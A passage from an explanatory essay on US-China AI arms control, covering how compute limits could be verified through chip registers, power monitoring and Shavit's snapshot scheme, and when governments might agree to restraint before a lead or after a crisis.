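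Both the United States and China have reasons to object to inspections. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo this year accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. A government that believes this will not readily let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic or OpenAI. China has fewer algorithms that Americans would want to steal, but American inspectors could learn how far behind it is and which data centres to attack in a crisis.

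Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and register where they go. Satellites can see large data centres being built. Inspectors could also look for heavy power use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would be very hard to hide because it needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes.

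A small violation would be harder to detect. A thousand H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 calculations in about a month, and they would need only 1.4 megawatts, which could easily pass for a factory's power use. To catch a run of that size, inspectors would have to know what individual chips were doing, and the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and to train a forbidden model the next.

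In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The chip's owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so that the model never left the country. The sample could be small. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, checking 3,000 at random would give about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000.

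This would work only for chips that a country had declared. Inspectors would still need the factory records to find the rest, and they have no complete list of the chips that companies have already sold or smuggled. Each side would also have to trust the device that takes the snapshots. In 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over a suspected backdoor in one of its chips, so they would be unlikely to accept an American monitor inside every chip. The two countries would probably have to design the monitors together.

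Limits on algorithms are much harder to verify. A better training method can fit in a short document or in a researcher's head, and it uses no land or power. A treaty could ban research into such methods, as the draft moratorium does, but inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. This is tolerable as long as a new method still needs many chips to produce something dangerous. Once a few hundred chips are enough, counting hardware will reveal little. Limits on computing power therefore work best if governments adopt them early.

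### Before a clear lead, or after a crisis

The United States and China might do better to make an agreement early, while nobody knows who will win and before one country pulls ahead. Suppose each government values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and mutual restraint at 60. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 50 to it, so both do better to hold back. A government that puts its chances at 80% will refuse, because racing is worth 80 to it.

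But governments have to recognise that the outcome is uncertain. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, neither will agree, although they cannot both be right. Something like this may already be happening, since each side has taken the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. In May Bessent said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Two months later, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

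Others expect governments to accept real limits only after a crisis has frightened them. Nuclear arms control gives this view some support, since the hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis within a year. But no near-war came before the Washington Naval Treaty, whose signatories mainly wanted to save money. Limits on AI would save governments less, because private companies are paying for it. The AI incident channel is another, smaller counterexample, which the two governments set up after weeks of public calls for stricter regulation, without a crisis on the scale of the Cuban one.

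In the example above, a fright could persuade the leading government to hold back even if it was still ahead. If that government, with its 80% chance of winning, came to believe that a race had a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, racing would be worth only 56 to it (0.7 × 80), less than the 60 from mutual restraint. Governments could learn from a crisis that the danger is this high. Learning it from research and smaller incidents would be safer, if leaders pay attention to them.

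Governments might also draw the wrong lesson from the crisis. In 1962 both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba, but after a disaster involving AI, each government might blame the other's models and decide to build faster. The damage might also be too great to undo. So the cautious course is to keep talking and build the means of inspection now, because governments that wait until after a crisis may want a treaty and have no way to check it. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai call the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. These groups could start on chip registers and shared monitoring devices without either country accepting a limit.
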